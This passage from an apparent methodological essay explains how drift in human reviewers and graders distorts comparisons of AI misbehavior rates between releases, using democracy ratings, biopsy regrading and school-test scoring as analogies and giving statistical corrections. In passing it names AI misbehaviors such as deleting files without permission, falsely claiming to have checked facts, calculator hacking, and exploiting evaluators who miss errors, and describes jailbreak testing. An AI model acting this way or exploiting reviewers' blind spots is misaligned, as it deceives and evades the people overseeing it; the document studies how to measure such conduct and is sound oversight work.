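Some time after the two batches, the same study's annotators labeled 180 more uses from 2026 papers, mixed with text written by GPT models. The first annotator's rate rose from 11.6% in the second batch to 17.9%, while the second annotator's fell from 10.0% to 5.0%. With only one annotator, the study would have reported either a 54% increase or a 50% decrease, depending on which one it used. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the first annotator had become more sensitive to the phrase through long exposure. They warn against comparing rates across sets and rely on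 comparisons within each set.

### Attention checks

Many labeling projects include attention checks, easy questions that a careful person should always get right, but these are a poor substitute for measuring drift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) reanalyzed labels that people had given to small photographs of things like cats and trucks. Nine annotators passed the attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Mou and colleagues picked these nine because their accuracy had declined, so the result shows that attention checks can miss drift but doesn't show that the problem is common.

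Experts' standards can also shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, meaning their false alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. If a developer's team labels the old release in the early morning and the new one in the late morning, such a shift could create an apparent difference between them. Mixing the two releases within each session also prevents this.

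### When the pool changes

Replacing reviewers can change a rate more than drift in their standards does, even if each reviewer is consistent. Across the 1,000 items, Zamaraeva's first annotator labeled 91 annoying and the second labeled 66, but only 19 items received that label from both. If the first had labeled output from an old release and the second from a new one, the rate would have fallen by 27% with no change in the material.

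A third annotator in the same study labeled 51 of the items. Of the 50 that all three could read, the third annotator called 35 annoying, the first called 4 and the second called 1. A review team of the first two would have had an average rate of 5% on these items, and adding the third as an equal member would have raised it to 27%. The third annotator also found 2019 and 2026 papers about equally annoying, so a team of such annotators would have missed the increase that the other two saw. Zamaraeva and colleagues left these labels out of their results.

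"Annoying" is an unusually personal standard, since annotators were told to go with their reaction. A rubric for deception should produce more agreement, but reviewers will still disagree. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) gave crowd workers a definition and 15 minutes of hands-on training, then asked them whether news interviewers had paraphrased their guests. Individual workers agreed with the majority of the others only 65% to 72% of the time. When a guest said that maybe the money would help, and the host replied that it couldn't hurt, 9 out of 20 workers called it a paraphrase. If only one reviewer sees such an item, the label depends on which reviewer it is.

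Developers often collect several labels and take the majority. This limits the influence of any one unusual person, and in Wegmann's random sample the crowd's majority agreed with the lead author 89% of the time. But it can magnify a change that affects the whole pool. Suppose 45% of the old pool would flag a certain kind of conversation, and 55% of the new pool would. The share of those conversations flagged rises by 10 points with single labels, but by 15 points, from 42.5% to 57.5%, with a majority of three.

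New recruits may also be less careful than the people they replace, especially if a developer hires many of them quickly. Publishing quality-check results separately for each group of recruits would reveal a drop in care but not a difference in strictness, because two careful reviewers can pass every check and still judge borderline cases differently.

### The dispute over democratic decline

Political scientists have argued about shifting standards on a much larger scale. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate countries on matters such as press freedom and the fairness of elections. Its indices show a worldwide decline in democracy over roughly the past decade. If the experts had become harsher during those years, the indices would have fallen even if governments had not changed their behavior.

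In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that this might have happened. They gathered indicators that require little judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline. They then simulated experts whose bias changed over time, and showed that this change alone could produce the gap between these indicators and expert ratings. Constant talk of democratic crisis could cause such a change by making experts interpret ambiguous events more negatively.

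Little and Meng did not claim to have proved bias. They also considered that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that leave elections and term limits intact and that only an informed observer would notice. They could not rule this out, but thought the existing evidence did not justify claiming a major global decline.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of them leaders of V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that objective indicators cover too little of what democracy means, since a government can harass journalists and pack the courts while still losing the occasional election. They added that choosing and coding "objective" facts also takes judgment. They reported little evidence in V-Dem's data that experts had grown harsher over time.

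Knutsen and colleagues also noted that several democracy measures with very different methods show a decline. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of those measures rely at least partly on human judgment, and the people judging follow the same news.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), by Weitzel, Gerring, Pemstein and Skaaning, is another paper from the same exchange. It used easily observed facts to predict the scores that each index would normally give. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less steeply than some of the original indices. This suggests that the decline was real and that judgment may have exaggerated it, although such facts would again miss the subtler methods.

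*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), by Bergeron-Boutin, Carey, Helmke and Rau, used 19 waves of a survey about American democracy. Experts who had taken part more often, or who had also worked for V-Dem, were no more pessimistic than the rest. This is good evidence against the idea that doing such work makes people harsher. But it is little help in detecting a mood that affects all experts at once, because frequent and occasional participants would then shift together. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not directly test Little and Meng's hypothesis.

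The most direct evidence would come from experts who rated the same fixed material at the beginning and end of the decade. Without such ratings, it is hard to tell from the data whether experts have become harsher or autocrats have become subtler.

An AI developer faces the same difficulty in the opposite direction. Suppose reviewers report less deception in a new release, but according to its logs it deletes files without permission as often as before. The reviewers may have become more lenient, or the model may have improved only in ways the logs do not record. Simple counts from logs are still worth publishing beside the reviewers' rates, because reviewers' moods cannot affect them and a large gap between the two is a reason to investigate.

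### Overlapping coders

V-Dem was designed to account for differences between experts, first by having their ratings overlap. It aims to have about five experts answer each question for each country. Some of them, whom V-Dem calls bridge coders, also rate a second country over many years. Others, called lateral coders, rate several additional countries for a single year.

If a Swedish expert consistently rates Hungary lower than Hungarian experts do for the same years, the Swede is probably stricter. V-Dem can then adjust for that strictness when it uses the same expert's ratings of Sweden. Experts who rate long periods link ratings across years in a similar way, and those who join later also rate some earlier years, so their ratings overlap with those of the experts they replaced.

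In a review of AI conversations, the equivalent is to keep some reviewers across both releases and have old and new reviewers label some of the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. This takes more shared conversations than a developer might expect. Suppose newcomers flag 50% more conversations than the old team. On 1,000 shared conversations, the old team flags 20 and the newcomers flag 30, including 5 that both teams flag. The old team alone therefore flags 15 and the newcomers alone flag 25, a difference that would not be statistically significant in an exact McNemar's test (p is about 0.15). The developer would need roughly 3,000 shared conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

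Overlap also depends on some reviewers staying. If a contractor's entire team leaves between releases, the developer has to bring back former reviewers to work briefly alongside the new team, or rely on material that both teams labeled at different times.

### Common test cases

V-Dem's second safeguard, anchoring vignettes, needs fewer ratings. Experts rate short descriptions of invented countries on the same scales they use for real ones. All the experts read the same descriptions, so differences in their ratings reflect differences in how they use the scales. Experts don't need to know anything about a second country to take part.

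A developer could write 40 short exchanges on either side of the rubric's boundary. In one, the model might write that it "checked" a figure when its log contains no search. In another, it might write that the figure "should be right." If old reviewers flag 16 of the 40 and new ones flag 24, the new reviewers are clearly stricter about this kind of case. The test takes each reviewer perhaps an hour. Random conversations would give much less information for the same effort, because nearly all of them are plainly acceptable.

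*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon, 2004) sets out the method's two assumptions. People must all understand each invented case in the same way, and each person must judge invented cases by the same standard as real ones. The second assumption is doubtful for AI reviewers, because a reviewer may recognize a test case and take more care over it.

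Short cases also measure only part of reviewer error. They show what a person counts as misbehavior once they have noticed it, but not whether they would notice a false claim on the ninth page of a coding session. The evaluators in Wen's experiment, who accepted more wrong answers after a model's training, might have rated every short case the same before and after. Some test cases should therefore be as long and untidy as real conversations, which makes them more expensive.

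### Estimating each reviewer's threshold

The third safeguard is a statistical model that uses the overlaps and the invented cases to put everyone's ratings on one scale. Pemstein and colleagues describe it in *The V-Dem Measurement Model*, a working paper that V-Dem updates with its data. For a reviewer who gives only yes-or-no labels, a simplified version is:

probability of a misbehavior label = Φ(discrimination × (severity − threshold))

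Severity is a property of the conversation, so it is the same for every reviewer. A reviewer's threshold is the severity at which they are equally likely to flag a conversation or let it pass. Their discrimination is how reliably they separate severe cases from mild ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. V-Dem's scales have several levels, so each of its experts has several thresholds.

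The model estimates all these values together. Suppose old and new reviewers label the same invented cases, all with severity 0, and discrimination is 1. If the old reviewers flag 16% of the cases and the new ones flag 31%, their thresholds are 1.0 and 0.5, respectively.

Suppose that the old reviewers flagged 16% of a set of difficult conversations from the old release, and the new reviewers flagged 16% of a similar set from the new release. Because the new reviewers are stricter, the new release must be milder. If all conversations in a set are equally severe, the new set's severity under the model is −0.5, and the old reviewers would have flagged only about 7% of it, a decline of more than half that doesn't appear in the raw labels.

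V-Dem has many ratings from some experts and few from others, so its model pulls uncertain thresholds toward those of similar experts. A developer would need the same precaution for a reviewer who worked for only a week. The developer would also have to record which reviewer gave each label and give anyone checking the analysis the individual labels with anonymized reviewer identifiers, not just a table of majority votes.

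The model's main weakness is the one at the center of the democracy dispute. V-Dem's standard version holds each expert's thresholds fixed from year to year. If one expert is stricter than the others, the difference shows up in the shared ratings. If all of them become stricter together, they still agree with each other, and the model attributes the change to the countries. In the example, if every reviewer's threshold fell from 1.0 to 0.5 between releases, the share of flagged conversations would rise from 16% to 31% for an unchanged model, and the estimates would wrongly show worse behavior.

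A developer can let reviewers' thresholds vary by release, but only if something else in the data stays fixed. Reviewers could label the same invented cases at every release, with a few replaced each time so that reviewers don't memorize them. Or, if the developer has kept its old conversations, today's team could relabel a sample of them. This comes close to rerunning an earlier review with current reviewers, which V-Dem cannot do with its past surveys.

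## Relabeling old samples: prostate biopsies and school tests

In relabeling, today's reviewers label an old sample again without seeing the original labels. The material is the same both times, so if they flag clearly more or less of it than the first reviewers did, the reviewing has changed. Unlike hidden repeats, relabeling works even when nobody from the original team is left. Medical researchers have used it to measure how much pathologists' standards had changed, and it is a routine part of scoring the main national school test in the United States.

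### The same biopsies, graded a decade apart

Pathologists examine prostate cancer tissue under a microscope and give it a Gleason score from 2 to 10, with higher scores for more aggressive-looking tumors. In *Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Journal of the National Cancer Institute, 2005), Albertsen, Hanley, Barrows and colleagues studied 1,858 biopsies from men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. A pathologist regraded the slides between 2002 and 2004 without seeing the original scores.

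The mean score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. Tissue on a slide doesn't become more aggressive, so the whole rise came from the grading. According to *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a later evidence review, 171 (38%) of the 454 biopsies that originally scored 6 got a higher score the second time.

Albertsen and colleagues then calculated how often the men had died of prostate cancer, adjusting for grade to compare men whose tumors were equally serious. With the original scores, the rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years (the equivalent of following 100 men for one year). With the new scores it was 1.50, or 28% lower, even though the men and their deaths were the same. If the two sets of scores had come from two generations of patients, the drop would have looked like a decade of progress in treatment.

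### How every grade can improve when nobody lives longer

Suppose 1,000 men have prostate cancer and 220 of them die of it within ten years. One pathologist calls 600 of the tumors low-grade and 400 high-grade. A second, stricter pathologist moves the 200 worst-looking low-grade tumors into the high-grade group. Of the 220 men who die, 40 had tumors that were moved.

| | Original grading | Regrading |
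|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 60 deaths among 600 men (10%) | 20 deaths among 400 men (5%) |
| High grade | 160 deaths among 400 men (40%) | 200 deaths among 600 men (33%) |
| All men | 220 deaths among 1,000 men (22%) | 220 deaths among 1,000 men (22%) |

The men who moved from the low-grade group to the high-grade group had a death rate of 20%. This was higher than the 5% among the men who stayed in the low-grade group and lower than the 40% among the men already in the high-grade group, so moving them lowered the death rate in both groups.

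Adjusting for grade combines the two false improvements into one. An analyst who keeps the mix at 600 low-grade and 400 high-grade men would expect 220 deaths at the original rates and about 163 at the new ones, a fall of 26%.

The effect is named after a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The effect can also mislead a developer that sorts misbehavior by severity. If reviewers start calling the worst of the "minor" incidents "serious," the share of incidents that harm a user can fall in both categories even though the model hasn't changed. The total number of harmful incidents would stay the same, so the developer should publish that total beside any breakdown by severity.

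The biopsy study has a weakness as a measure of change over time, because a single prostate cancer specialist did all the regrading, while the evidence review lists the number and type of the original pathologists as unspecified. Part of the 0.85-point rise may therefore reflect how specialists grade, or how this one did, rather than how the profession had changed by 2002. The review found only four studies of drift in the threshold for a score of 6, and rated two of them at high risk of bias.

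A developer would create the same ambiguity by giving its old sample of conversations to its most experienced reviewer. The reviewers who label the new release should also relabel the old sample, each handling the same share of both.

### Trend scoring in school tests

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students and reports how their results change over the years. Machines can mark the multiple-choice questions, but people have to score the written answers. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the program, says 231 scorers marked about 1.5 million written answers in 2022 in reading alone. If they scored more generously than the 2019 scorers, NCES could report an improvement in reading that hadn't happened.

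NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* (2005) describes the safeguard, called trend scoring. Scorers rescore students' answers from earlier years alongside the current ones, and NCES compares the new scores for the earlier answers with the original scores. Scorers must meet the criteria before they start on the current year's answers and keep meeting them to continue. NCES also rarely changes a question's scoring guide after its first full use, so scorers in different years usually work from the same guide.

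NCES compares the agreement between new and old scores with how often scorers agreed with each other in the earlier year, because even two people scoring in the same week sometimes disagree. Agreement across years should be within 8 percent of that earlier level for questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10 percent for questions with four to six. For example, if pairs of scorers originally agreed on 90% of the answers to a question with two possible scores, today's scorers should match the old scores on at least about 82%. NCES also expects a Cohen's kappa above 0.7 for questions with two or three possible scores and above 0.6 for those with four to six. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

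Scorers of a 2020 reading test for nine-year-olds rescored 1,000 answers from 2012 for each of three questions. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports that they gave the same score as the original scorers to 77%, 93% and 83% of the answers. Kappa was 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69, above the threshold for questions of this kind. The percentages include blank, off-task and illegible answers, on which scorers presumably agree more easily. Kappa excludes these answers, which left 900 per question.

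### Agreement and drift are different things

Scorers can disagree often without becoming stricter or more lenient. NAEP therefore has a second check, set out in NCES's *t statistics*, which looks at the direction of the changes:

t = mean change in score ÷ standard error of that mean

Suppose today's scorers give 60 of 1,000 old answers one point more than before, 30 one point less, and the rest the same score. Agreement is 91%, the mean change is 0.03 points with a standard error of about 0.0094, and t is 3.2. If 45 answers had moved each way, agreement would still be 91%, but t would be zero.

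Under this rule, scoring stops when t falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. The trainer and supervisor then work out what went wrong, and usually discuss more answers with the scorers or retrain them. NCES acknowledges that with large samples the rule stops about 15% of teams that have not drifted. Researchers usually accept a false alarm rate of only 5%, but a false alarm here only pauses scoring, which is less serious than missing a drift that could distort a national trend.

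When misbehavior is rare, a developer that reports only the percentage agreement with previous labels tells readers almost nothing about drift. If the old reviewers flagged 20 of 1,000 conversations and today's reviewers flag the same 20 plus 20 more, the two teams agree on 98% of the sample, yet the apparent rate has doubled. Here t is about 4.5, and kappa is 0.66, just below NCES's threshold for simple questions.

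Albertsen and colleagues relabeled old biopsies to measure a shift after it had happened, whereas NAEP rescores old answers to try to prevent one. It holds new scorers to the old scorers' standard, including any mistakes in it. This mostly helps when comparing two model releases, since errors that stay equal shrink a difference but don't reverse it. But it is a poor way to measure how much misbehavior there is, because if the first team of reviewers missed half of it, supervisors would retrain a more accurate second team to miss that half too.

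### Which old conversations to relabel

A random sample of 1,000 conversations may contain only 20 with misbehavior, so a developer may prefer to draw half of its sample from conversations that the first reviewers flagged. But in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the testing organization ETS, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show that choosing old answers for rescoring based on their original scores can create the appearance of drift.

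Suppose reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. In 10,000 conversations, 200 of which contain misbehavior, they flag 209, and 49 of those flags are wrong. The developer then picks 200 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations at random and gives them to a second team with the same error rates.

About 153 of the 200 flagged conversations contain misbehavior, and the second team catches about 122 of them. It clears nearly all of the other 47 and flags one or two of the 200 previously unflagged conversations. The number of flags falls from 200 to about 124, and the developer concludes that its reviewers have become 38% more lenient.

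This happens because a sample of flagged conversations includes the first team's false alarms, which a second team with independent errors will seldom repeat. The false drop is smaller if some conversations mislead both teams. In simulations of scorers who had not changed, Donoghue and Sgammato found that a standard test indicated drift far too often when the sample had equal numbers of answers at each old score. The test worked well when the sample followed the original distribution of scores. They note that the same problem arises when one automated scoring engine replaces another.

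The finding that 38% of Gleason 6 biopsies moved up has the same flaw. It counts only biopsies with one original score, and the first pathologists will have scored some of those too low by chance. The mean over all 1,858 biopsies isn't limited to one original score.

The simplest fix is to sample at random and accept that detecting even a 50% rise in flags can take about 3,000 conversations, as calculated earlier for overlapping teams.

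Another option is to weight the results. In the example, the second team flags 61% of the previously flagged conversations, which represent 209 of the full 10,000, and 0.8% of the unflagged ones, which represent the other 9,791. The weighted total is 128 plus 81, or 209, the same as the first team's. But the 81 is based on one or two flags, and one more would add 49 to the total. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that reweighting corrects the expected result but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests will work.

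Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a comparison that takes more planning. They take answers that originally got a certain score and compare today's scores with the second scores that other people gave at the time. Chance disagreement affects both, so any remaining difference is drift. In their simulations, this comparison raised a false alarm only about 2% of the time, however they drew the sample. A developer can use this method only if two people labeled some of the old conversations when they were new. NCES has second scorers check roughly 1,000 answers per question in its large assessments and 500 in smaller ones.

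### Keeping the evidence the same

A second pathologist can examine the same biopsy slide as the first. NAEP scorers see each answer on a screen without the student's other answers. An AI conversation is harder to preserve because what reviewers can judge also depends on the files the model opened, the output of its tools, its system prompt and its chain of thought. A developer needs to store all of these, along with the rubric and each original label.

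Better evidence can change what a label means even if reviewers keep the same standards. *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985), which named this effect, compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had higher six-month survival, both overall and within each of the three main stages. But doctors had examined them with new kinds of scans, which revealed symptomless spread that earlier doctors could not have seen, so the stages no longer meant the same thing.

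The researchers also compared the two groups using only the older kinds of diagnostic information, which existed for both. On that evidence, the later patients had a better outlook from the start.

When reviewers relabel old AI conversations, they can flag either more or fewer than the first reviewers did. Suppose the first reviewers could read a model's tool logs, caught 80% of the misbehavior and flagged 2.09% of conversations. The developer has since deleted the logs. From the text alone, today's reviewers catch 50% of the misbehavior and flag 1.49% of the same conversations. They seem more lenient, but they would have done just as well with the logs. If the developer then uses 1.49% as the baseline for a new release that still has its logs, an equally well-behaved model will be flagged at 2.09% and seem to misbehave 40% more often.

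As in the lung study, the remedy is to show reviewers only the kinds of records that both releases have. This makes the comparison fairer, but reviewers will miss more misbehavior in both releases, and the comparison will exclude kinds that they can identify only from the chain of thought, such as OpenAI's "fabricated facts." Reviewers could label the new release with and without the extra records to see how much these matter, though the effect might be different for the old release.

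Sometimes no fair comparison is possible. When students first took NAEP's writing test on computers, in 2011, NCES published no figures for agreement with earlier years, because the switch meant the results could not be compared with those of past writing tests.

### Conversations that no longer exist

Privacy rules may require a developer to delete conversations after a set time or when a user asks. People may be more likely to delete a conversation about their health or one that went badly, which would make the surviving conversations less typical. Random deletion would only make the sample smaller.

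Suppose users delete half of the conversations in which the model misbehaved and a tenth of the rest. Of 10,000 conversations, 8,920 remain, including 100 in which the model misbehaved. Reviewers whose standards have not changed would flag about 124 of the remaining conversations, or 1.39%. The published rate was 2.09%, so they would seem to flag a third less often than they used to.

The developer can avoid this by comparing the new and old labels for the same surviving conversations, but only if it kept each conversation's label, not just the total. This comparison doesn't show how today's reviewers would have judged the deleted conversations. The surviving conversations are also a poor baseline for a new release, because its users have had less time to delete conversations.

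Removing names and other personal details loses less than deleting records, but it still alters the evidence, and OpenAI suspects that it caused false alarms in one of its comparisons. If the developer redacts the old sample, it should redact the new one in the same way. A better plan is to set aside a random sample of full records at each release, with users' permission to keep them. Users who give permission may still differ from those who refuse, but if the rules for asking stay the same, that difference is more likely to affect both releases alike.

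### Hiding the period

Albertsen's pathologist did not know the original scores. Reviewers relabeling AI conversations should not know the original labels either, because someone who sees that a colleague flagged a conversation will look harder for a reason to flag it. They also should not know which model version they are reading, because a reviewer who expects the old model to be worse may judge the new one more leniently.

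Dates, news events and a model's habits of phrasing can reveal the release even after the model's name is removed. After the review, the developer can ask reviewers to guess which release each conversation came from. If the sample is split evenly between two releases and reviewers guess correctly much more than half the time, they were not blind to the release.

Reviewers also need to see the old and new conversations in random order, so that any drift affects both equally. NAEP requires scorers to pass a test on old answers before they start on new ones. This is useful for training, but scorers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Their scores on the old answers that NCES spreads through the rest of the scoring period are better evidence of how they normally work.

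### Why relabeling cannot vouch for a new release

Even a perfect relabeling study does not show which team was right. If the old team flagged 209 conversations and today's team flags 160, the drop could mean that today's reviewers have stopped raising 49 false alarms or that they are missing 49 cases of real misbehavior.

The measured shift also depends on what the old samples contain. Reviewers who have become stricter about exaggeration, but not about false claims to have finished a task, will add many flags to a release that exaggerates and few to one that doesn't. Comparing today's labels for both releases is therefore safer than calculating a correction from the old release and applying it to the new one.

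A more serious limit is that an old sample contains only misbehavior by older models. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so today's reviewers could match every original label on any number of GPT-5 conversations and still be unable to recognize calculator hacking. The same problem can occur with a familiar kind of error, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study. Relabeling the untrained model's answers would presumably have shown little change in the evaluators, but they caught a much smaller share of the trained model's errors than of the untrained model's.

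This is less of a problem for school tests, because children in 2020 answered the same questions as children in 2012 and presumably made many of the same mistakes. When a new type of answer appears, NCES adds notes to the training materials on how to score it. The notes help later scorers treat such answers consistently, but they don't measure how many the current scorers got wrong.

With a new release, by contrast, the developer has changed how the model responds. To measure how much of the model's misbehavior reviewers catch, the developer needs conversations from that release that already have trustworthy labels.

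## Calibration sets: shared, separate and matched

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. In one of OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes most of that gap to grader errors.

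StrongREJECT v2 tests a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. A grader scored how harmful each answer was. OpenAI's staff then reviewed many errors by hand and found that the grader often marked an answer as harmful when the model had redirected the request to something safe instead of bluntly refusing.

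In one case, a landlord who disliked children, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused to advise on discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone.

These errors affected every model but were more common on the Claude models. After accounting for them, OpenAI judged Claude to be on par with o3 rather than slightly behind it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly weaker. OpenAI gives no corrected scores and does not say how many answers its staff read, so readers cannot check the size of the correction. The conclusion is more credible because it went against OpenAI's own models.

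OpenAI's scoring method probably magnified the false alarms, because it counts only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Suppose a model gives fully harmful answers to 12 of 1,200 attempts and safe answers to the rest. The worst tenth is 120 answers, so the model should score 0.90. If the grader wrongly marks another 12 answers as fully harmful, about 1% of the safe ones, the score drops to 0.80 and the model seems to fail twice as often.

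The same thing could happen between two releases of one model if the newer one redirects requests that the older one refused. To find out, the developer needs a calibration set that includes the newer model's answers.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Once a developer has measured sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, it can work back from the apparent rate to the true one. The usual method comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

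corrected rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

The numerator removes the apparent rate that false alarms alone would produce. Dividing by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, corrects for the shrinkage that reviewer error causes. With an apparent rate of 2.09%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, the corrected rate is (0.0209 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ 0.795, which is 2%.

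In practice the developer only has estimates of the two error rates, so the corrected rate is less certain than the apparent one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model graders and give a formula for its variance:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here a is the apparent rate in n conversations, t is the corrected rate, and sp and se are specificity and sensitivity. The calibration set contains m₀ acceptable conversations and m₁ with misbehavior.

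If the developer samples 10,000 conversations and has a calibration set of 1,000 acceptable ones and 200 with misbehavior, the corrected rate of 2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 2.7%. Roughly two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, and less than 5% comes from uncertainty about sensitivity. So when misbehavior is rare, most of the calibration set should be acceptable conversations. In this example, the best split of the 1,200 reference labels would be about 1,075 acceptable conversations and 125 with misbehavior.

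Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set, perhaps ten of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. This works for the error-prone graders in their examples but badly for a reviewer with 99.5% specificity, who would usually raise no false alarms on ten acceptable conversations.

A calibration set that is too small can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether the items that language models recommended were in a catalog. For the film catalog, the specificity estimate was based on three reference labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In a misbehavior review, the corrected rate is negative whenever the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. The paper kept its raw rates as the main result, which seems right.

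### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and his co-authors proposed a more direct correction, which doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted labels with a machine's labels for a much larger set. For a misbehavior rate, experts label a random sample of the release's conversations. The developer sees how far off the grader was on that sample and adjusts the grader's overall rate by the same amount:

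estimate = grader's rate on all conversations + (experts' rate − grader's rate on the labeled sample)

Suppose the grader flags 2.09% of 10,000 conversations. Experts label a random sample of 1,000 of them and find misbehavior in 2.4%, while the grader flagged 2.2% of the same 1,000. The grader was 0.2 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 2.29%.

This method makes no assumption about how the grader errs. Zhang and Martinez point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that it is valid because of how the developer chooses the labeled sample. If the experts label mostly difficult conversations and the developer does not weight the results to correct for this, the adjustment will be wrong for ordinary ones.

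The original method can do worse than the experts' labels alone when the grader is poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (grader's rate on all conversations − grader's rate on the labeled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out. The method uses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For reviewers with the error rates in the example, λ would be about 0.7, and the margin of error would be about 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 for the experts' 1,000 labels alone. As J approaches zero, so does λ, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes very unstable because it divides by J.

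Zhang and Martinez used 52,500 judgments from seven models to test whether developers can avoid expert labels by having a grader judge each item many times. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their benchmark, ten judgments of one item carried only as much information as one or two independent ones, because a grader that misreads an answer once tends to misread it again. A standard statistical model that infers error rates from repeated judgments without reference labels gave 95% confidence intervals for the false acceptance rate that missed the true value in all 42 settings. Their improved model did much better, but it assumes the repeated judgments vary in a particular way, which a developer can't confirm without some reference labels.

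### Using one model's calibration set for another

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse the old release's calibration set for the new one. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased when misbehavior is more common in one set of conversations than in another. Sensitivity and specificity describe how reviewers judge conversations with and without misbehavior, and neither depends on how common misbehavior is.

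Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage. With a true rate of 3%, the example reviewers report 2.885%, so the method adds 0.115 points. Adding the same amount for a new release with a true rate of 2% and an apparent rate of 2.09% gives an estimate of about 2.2%, even though the reviewers' error rates have not changed. Fiedler proves that a borrowed calibration set gives an unbiased estimate only if λ equals 1/J, which turns the method into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

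Sharing a calibration set also makes the comparison look more precise. Suppose the true rate falls from 3% to 2% between releases, and the developer uses the same 1,200 reference labels to correct both apparent rates. The specificity estimate cancels when the developer subtracts one corrected rate from the other, so the estimated improvement is 1 percentage point, with an interval of about 0.45 to 1.55. With a separate calibration set of the same size for each release, the developer needs twice as many labels and gets an interval of about 0.03 to 1.97. The shared set gives a narrower interval only because the calculation assumes that reviewers have the same error rates on both releases.

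Correcting with an old calibration set can make a comparison worse if the reviewer's sensitivity or specificity has changed. Suppose the true rate stays at 2% and specificity at 99.5%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. The apparent rate then falls from 2.09% to 1.49%. Correcting the new rate with the old calibration set gives (0.0149 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ 0.795, or about 1.25%. The correction therefore increases the false decline from 29% to 38%.

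Fiedler derives the size of this error:

bias = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] ÷ J

Here, J is the value from the borrowed calibration set. In the example, the bias is 0.02 × (−0.30) ÷ 0.795, or about −0.75 points. A half-point fall in specificity would produce a bias of +0.62 points, nearly as large and in the opposite direction.

### Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions

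Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplies the reference labels. The models were Gemma 3 12B from Google and Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba. A grader, Mistral Large, received each question and the model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the grader accepted.

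Fiedler set aside a random third of the 717 biology questions for calibration. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers. This treated Qwen as an existing model that experts had already checked and Gemma as a new one with no budget for labeling, which is very close to the situation of a developer with a new release.

Mistral Large was a poor judge of both models' answers, especially Gemma's. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma's, but also around 60% to 65% of each model's wrong answers. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for Gemma's J included zero.

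| Biology, graded by Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw labels | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
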